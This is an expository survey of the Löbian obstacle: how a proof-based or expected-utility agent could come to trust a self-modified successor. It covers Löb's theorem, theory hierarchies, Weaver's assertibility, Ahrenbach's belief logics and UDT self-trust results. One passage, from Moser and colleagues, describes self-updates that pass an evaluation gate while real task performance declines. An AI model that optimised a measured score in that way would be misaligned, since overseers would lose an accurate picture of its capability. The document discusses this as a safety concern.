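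In a simple version of their model, a parent program acts in a world that is also a program. Let Safe(a) be the sentence stating that the world program meets the goal when its input is action a. Because Safe(a) doesn't start with "if I take a", the misleading proofs of the 5-and-10 problem don't arise. The parent takes an action only if it finds a PA proof that the action is safe. Otherwise it does nothing, which we assume is harmless. One possible action is to build a child that follows the same rule but searches faster or considers more actions.

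Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted the parent to be able to approve the child without working out what the child will do. They named this requirement the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. A parent would gain little from building a child if it had to predict everything the child would do.

### Where the approval fails

To approve the child, the parent has to prove that whatever the child does is safe. The natural argument has three lines:

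1. If the child takes a, then □Safe(a).
2. If □Safe(a), then Safe(a).
3. So if the child takes a, then Safe(a).

The parent can prove line 1 by reading the child's code. But by Löb's theorem, PA proves line 2 only for actions that PA already proves safe. This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose the designers add line 2 as an axiom for every action and let both programs use the enlarged theory. The child now acts on proofs in that theory, so □ in line 2 has to refer to it too. By Löb's theorem, the enlarged theory then proves Safe(a) for every a, including the harmful ones. The parent would approve the child, but either program would also be permitted to take any action.

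For example, suppose the child must deliver a parcel by bridge or tunnel. In the world program, the parcel is lost on the bridge and arrives through the tunnel, and PA proves both facts. The child takes the bridge if PA proves the bridge is safe, and otherwise takes the tunnel if PA proves the tunnel is safe. Since PA refutes Safe(bridge), the child takes the bridge exactly if □⊥ holds.

| Level | □Safe(bridge) | □Safe(tunnel) | Child takes | Parcel |
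|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | bridge | lost |
| 1 onward | false | true | tunnel | arrives |

The parent knows everything about both routes but cannot approve the child, because to do so it would have to prove that PA is consistent. If the child checked the tunnel first, the parent could approve the child, but only by working out that the child takes the tunnel.

Now suppose there is also a ferry, and the child only decides whether to take it or stay at home. The parent can approve this child only if PA proves □Safe(ferry) → Safe(ferry). By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the ferry is safe, so the parent cannot leave it to the child to determine whether the ferry is safe.

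If PA is sound, the child and all its descendants take only safe actions. Anyone who accepts the soundness of PA can prove this, but the parent cannot, because it reasons in PA. Two FairBots benefit from the same theorem, Löb's, because their own rule guarantees that they cooperate if PA proves that they do, whereas no rule in the child's code can make the ferry safe.

The obstacle for a single action comes from Löb's theorem, so it depends on the diagonal lemma and all three derivability conditions. Trust in every statement at once fails for a simpler reason, which needs only the diagonal lemma and D1. A theory that proved □A → A for every A would prove it for its own Gödel sentence G. As we saw, it would then prove G, and by D1 also □G, which contradicts G. Neither argument uses GL's decision procedure, the fixed point theorem or Solovay's theorems. The table of levels is a convenience,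 and Gödel's second theorem gives the same answer for the bridge.

The obstacle for a tiling agent is that the parent rejects a child that follows the parent's own rule. People sometimes confuse this with undecidability. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) proves that no program that always halts can accept exactly the updates that improve an agent. For any program that always halts, one can write an update that runs the program on the update's own code, then fails if the program accepts it and succeeds if the program rejects it. A program that accepts only updates with a proof of improvement is safe if its proof system is sound, but it misses infinitely many real improvements. The designers of a tiling agent can tolerate missing those.

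### Checking the child's work

A parent doesn't need to trust its child if the child submits each proposed action with a proof that the action is safe, because the parent can check the proof before the child acts. But the parent then has to be involved in every decision, so this method never lets it approve a child that acts independently.

Limiting the child's search also removes the obstacle in its strict form. Suppose the child considers only proofs of at most k symbols. For each action a, PA proves "if Safe(a) has a proof of at most k symbols, then Safe(a)", because either such a proof exists and PA proves Safe(a), or none exists and PA can confirm this by a finite check. But the obvious way to find out which case holds is to search the same proofs as the child. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem would apply to a single short argument covering every k, provided that the limit meets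 the theorem's growth condition.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes how the difficulty arises even without a successor. An agent might learn from an assistant that PA proves A without seeing the proof, or it might prove that a proof of A exists when that proof is far too long to write out. In both cases the agent knows □A but can't infer A from that.

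Weaver first considers letting the agent treat a proof of □A as permission to do anything that a proof of A permits. If PA is sound this is safe, because PA then proves □A only when it proves A. But it leaves two gaps:

- **General statements.** PA can prove that each instance A(n) is provable without proving that A(n) holds for all n. This happens in the earlier example where A(n) states that n does not code a proof of ⊥. PA proves that every instance is provable, because either n is not such a code, which PA can check, or PA is inconsistent and proves everything. Weaver points out that every consistent theory of this kind has the same gap.
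- **Disjunctions.** PA can prove A ∨ □A without proving A or □A. For example, let A be ¬□⊥. By the formalized second incompleteness theorem, □A is equivalent to □⊥, so A ∨ □A amounts to "PA is consistent or it isn't".

One might try to close these gaps with a sentence that allows any number of boxes. For each action a, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ such that

PA ⊢ ψ ↔ (Safe(a) ∨ □ψ).

ψ is intended to mean that a is safe, or provably safe, or provably provably safe, and so on. But PA proves □ψ → ψ, so by Löb's theorem it proves ψ for every action. An agent that accepted ψ as permission would allow itself any action. Much like Henkin's sentence, ψ is provable because of its form, regardless of the content of Safe(a).

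Weaver instead adds a predicate Assert, where Assert(A) means "there is a perfect rational justification for A". The axioms include the scheme A → Assert(A) but not its converse, Assert(A) → A. The logic is intuitionistic, so it does not assume that each sentence about Assert is either true or false. The extended theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible. It also derives Assert(A) from A ∨ □A, where □ now means provability in the extended theory. If it proves that every A(n) is provable, it can conclude Assert(for all n, A(n)).

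An agent can therefore accept a proof of Assert(A) as permission to act, but it still cannot infer A from Assert(A). If its child acts on proofs of Assert(Safe(a)), the parent can conclude only Assert(Assert(Safe(a))), so each generation adds a layer. Weaver's proof that these layers are harmless assumes that the original theory is sound. Under that assumption, the extended theory never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible, or assertibly assertible, and so on for any number of layers.

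### Giving each generation a different theory

Another way to avoid the obstacle is to give the child a weaker theory than the parent's. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ add to Tₙ every sentence "if Tₙ proves A, then A". A parent that uses T₃ can approve a child that uses T₂, since it only has to trust a theory weaker than its own. That child can approve a grandchild that uses T₁, and the grandchild can approve a successor that uses T₀, but that successor cannot approve anyone in this way.

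The theories PA+n, which add only consistency statements, are sometimes enough. A PA+1 parent can approve the child in the bridge example. More generally, for any sentence stating that some checkable disaster never happens, PA+1 proves that the sentence is true if PA proves it. If the disaster happened, PA would prove that it did, so a PA proof of the opposite would make PA inconsistent. But consistency statements are not enough when the goal is for something to happen eventually. For instance, PA+1 does not prove □□⊥ → □⊥, because it would then prove its own consistency.

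Starting with a stronger theory allows more generations, but still only finitely many. A parent could use a theory that combines all the Tₙ, but its child would have to use some particular Tₙ, which leaves a finite number of generations after it. Indexing the theories by larger infinite ordinals doesn't help either, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. Each child can also prove less than its parent, which defeats the purpose of building better successors.

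Suppose the trust runs in the opposite direction, with T₀ trusting T₁, T₁ trusting T₂, and so on without end, so that no theory trusts itself and no child is weaker than its parent. If the same recipe defines every theory, T₀ can prove that raising every index by one turns a T₀ proof into a T₁ proof. So T₀ can prove that T₁ proves whatever T₀ proves. Since T₀ trusts T₁, it then trusts itself, and by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

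Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft repairs this with a condition. Theory Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ only if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF). If ZF is consistent, PA can prove that the condition holds for each particular n, so each theory trusts the next. But PA cannot prove it for all n at once, so T₀ cannot show that raising the indices always works. The construction is consistent if ZF is, because if T₀ led to a contradiction, a modest extension of PA could prove that ZF is consistent, which that extension is too weak to do.

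This approach has a serious drawback. T₀ proves that it would be inconsistent if the condition held for every n, so it proves that the condition fails for some n, and therefore that ZF is inconsistent. A FairBot that searched for proofs in T₀ would cooperate with a program that cooperates if and only if ZF is inconsistent. If ZF is consistent, that program defects, and FairBot gets 0.

The draft's second construction adds a symbol k for an unspecified number. Its new axiom states that if k is positive and the theory proves some statement about k, then the statement is true of k − 1. One can show step by step that k could be any number:

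1. If k is 0, the axiom makes no claim, so it is true.
2. Suppose all the axioms are true when k is n. Then all the theorems are true when k is n.
3. Now let k be n + 1. The axiom claims only that the theorems are true of n, which step 2 guarantees.

Agents can use k as a time horizon and act only on a proof that the goal will hold for the next k steps. If the child follows this rule, the parent can conclude that the goal will hold for k − 1 steps after the child takes over, and the parent's own step brings the total to k. If k is 0, there is nothing to prove. Every generation can use the same theory. However, the theory cannot prove even that k is greater than 0, and it is unclear what an agent that reasoned this way would believe about k.

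### Logics of belief without Löb's theorem

These constructions all keep the derivability conditions, but Seth Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* drops D3. It concerns knowledge and belief rather than proof, so here BA means that an agent believes A, and KA that it knows A. KD45, the usual logic of belief, has counterparts of all three derivability conditions and the axiom ¬B⊥, which means that the agent does not believe a contradiction. If the agent can also consider sentences like L in Löb's proof, then Löb's theorem holds for B. The argument that derived Gödel's second theorem from Löb's then shows that the agent believes ⊥, which contradicts the axiom. Ahrenbach shows that S5 and S4, the usual logics of knowledge, fail in a similar way.

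Ahrenbach proposes two logics that omit BA → BBA, the counterpart of D3. Both keep distribution, necessitation and ¬B⊥, and in both, whatever the agent knows is true and believed. The first adds BA → ¬B¬KA, meaning that if the agent believes A, it does not believe that it fails to know A. The second instead has the weaker axiom BA → ¬K¬KA.

Löb's theorem fails for belief in these logics. The earlier model, whose single world is accessible from itself, satisfies their axioms. If p is false in that world, B(Bp → p) is true there but Bp is false.

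But avoiding Löb's theorem is not enough to make the logics consistent. Ahrenbach argues that agents should be able to reason about self-referential sentences, and one such sentence, D, is equivalent to ¬KD. If the agent knew D, then D would be true, so the agent would not know it. The logic therefore proves ¬KD, and hence D. By necessitation it also proves KD, a contradiction. This argument, known as the knower paradox, uses no counterpart of D3, so both logics have to exclude D or give up another axiom.

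The paradox depends on the truth axiom for knowledge, so it doesn't affect belief directly. A parent that trusted a child with the same beliefs, however, would need B(BA → A) for every A, and neither logic includes this. Adding it leads to a contradiction even without D3. Let D now be a sentence equivalent to ¬BD:

1. By necessitation, the agent believes that D is equivalent to ¬BD.
2. By the new axiom, it believes BD → D, so it also believes BD → ¬BD, which amounts to ¬BD.
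3. Since it believes that ¬BD implies D, it believes D. So the logic proves BD.
4. By necessitation, it also believes BD. By step 2 it believes ¬BD, so it believes a contradiction, which the axiom ¬B⊥ rules out.

In any case, designers cannot drop D3 for an agent that acts on proofs in PA, because the standard provability formula satisfies it.

### Replacing proof with expected utility

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, which suggested that expected-utility maximizers might be able to trust their successors. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, proved results of this kind for updateless decision theory. They define an agent as trusting a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version. The definition also covers people deciding whether to trust an AI system, and AI systems that should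 let people modify them.

Two versions of updateless decision theory (UDT) differ in how much they choose at once. UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy, meaning a response to every possible observation. UDT 1.0 chooses a response to one observation at a time, picking the action with the highest expected utility given that the agent responds to that observation with that action. Both calculate expected utility with the agent's original probabilities instead of updating them.

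The theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes only that a policy's utility is determined by the behavior it produces, counting the effects of any self-modification. For every policy that includes modifications, another policy behaves the same way without them and so has the same utility. UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in a single decision and so never has to trust a later one.

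UDT 1.0 does make separate decisions, and this can give it a reason to modify itself. In one of the paper's examples, an agent presses a red or green button twice, and forgets the first press before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. On the second try, it learns which try it is on. Suppose it is 90% sure that it will press red the second time. Pressing red first is then worth $4.50 on average, and pressing green first is worth $1. If it could press green first and rewrite its second response to green, it would get $10.

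The main theorem excludes such cases. It makes five assumptions:

- **Limited Self-Modification.** A modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is not itself a modification.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Modifying a later response is worth exactly as much as pretending to modify it, given that the agent would respond in the new way anyway.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** The agent considers the best pair of responses to two observations. It expects to do at least as well if it knows only that its later response will come from the best pair as it would if it knew which response that was.
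- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the later response it would choose on its own also belongs to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it may not know which actions this leads to.

The theorem states that under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a modification. The proof compares a modification with the best action that modifies nothing:

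1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the modification is worth the same as a pair of responses, one now and one later, where the present one modifies nothing.
2. That pair is worth no more than the best such pair.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than acting well now and knowing only that the later response will come from the best pair.
4. By Action Coordination, the later response from the best pair is the one that UDT 1.0 would choose on its own.
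5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain that it will choose this response, so the condition adds nothing. The modification is therefore worth no more than the best action that modifies nothing.

The result respects the Vingean principle because the agent doesn't need to predict its later action. It uses neither a provability predicate nor Löb's theorem. The assumption of Faith in Joint Argmax has much of the role that "whatever my system proves is true" would have for a proof-based agent. Demski and colleagues call this assumption rather strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

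Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches. The assumptions involve the agent's expectations about its own expectations, and the best-developed consistent framework they cite for these, by Paul Christiano and colleagues, cannot run on a real computer. Logical inductors are computable, but their early probabilities can be almost arbitrary, which is a problem for a theory that relies on the agent's original probabilities. Demski and colleagues conjecture that extra constraints on the probabilities would solve this.

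*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of research notes, weakens the strongest assumption. If the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most ε, then no modification is better than the best ordinary action by more than ε. The error enters only at step 3 and does not grow afterward. For the agent to trust itself fully in the long run, ε must approach zero as it learns, for every pair of observations that a modification could connect. The proposed way to achieve this is to use agents that learn how well their own choices turn out.

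*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers self-trust in a reasoner that estimates quantities from heuristic arguments instead of proofs. If such an estimator learns that a good argument for a large value exists, it should perhaps raise its estimate without seeing the argument. One could add such a rule, but the paper concludes that nobody can usefully study it without a much clearer idea of how the estimator would work.

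### Whether the obstacle matters

Yudkowsky argued for proof on the grounds that small risks add up over many self-modifications. If each of 1,000 modifications independently has a 0.1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. This calculation assumes that the risk stays constant. If better successors also became better at checking, and each modification were half as risky as the one before, the total risk would stay below 0.2% however many modifications there were.

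Moser and colleagues give an example in which errors do accumulate, although every check is correct. An agent has four tasks, and a gate accepts an update if the new version completes more tasks within a time limit.

| Version | Tasks completed within the limit | Tasks completed eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 4 |
| After one update | 1 | 3 |
| After two updates | 2 | 2 |

With each update, the agent becomes fast at one task and gives up another that it used to complete slowly. The gate measures its score perfectly, but real performance falls each time. This supports the worry about long chains of modifications, but a proof about the wrong score would not have prevented the decline. Moser and colleagues recommend an ordinary engineering remedy, retesting periodically with a longer limit.

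*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations, because the agent has to assume prior probabilities for its observations and for the reliability of its own memory. This is a good reason not to expect certainty about what an action will do. The argument is weaker when an agent is checking whether two programs follow the same rule, since it can settle this from the code.

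Some critics who worked on program verification thought the argument was too abstract. They pointed out that existing tools already prove useful facts about complicated software, and that a self-modifying system could restrict itself to changes that are easy to verify. Defenders replied that these tools analyze what a particular program does, whereas the first agent in a long chain would have to approve a program that designs further programs using methods the first agent doesn't understand. It could do this only by reasoning that its successor reasons correctly, and Löb's theorem applies to that kind of reasoning.

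Recent systems and proposals have weaker requirements. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code to do better on programming tasks, for example by improving its editing tools and adding a record of earlier attempts. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine, which would change its code only after proving that the change was an improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the Löbian obstacle as a limit on self-improvement, then requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

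A commenter on the LessWrong post *seeking collaborators* asked whether the obstacle is central if a system improves itself under a fixed meta level. In the parcel model, the designers could give the parent a rule that lets it take any action that PA proves safe and build any child that provably follows the same rule. If PA is sound, no program in the chain takes a harmful action, and none has to prove that PA is sound.

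This works when the goal is to avoid harm. If the goal is to deliver the parcel, each program could build another and leave the delivery to it, so the parcel would never arrive. The chain can also never replace PA with a stronger theory, and every descendant inherits any mistake in the designers' rule. The researcher who replied to the commenter did not defend the obstacle's importance. The researcher had lost interest in the Löbian approach because results based on probability seemed strong enough and their solutions looked less suspicious.
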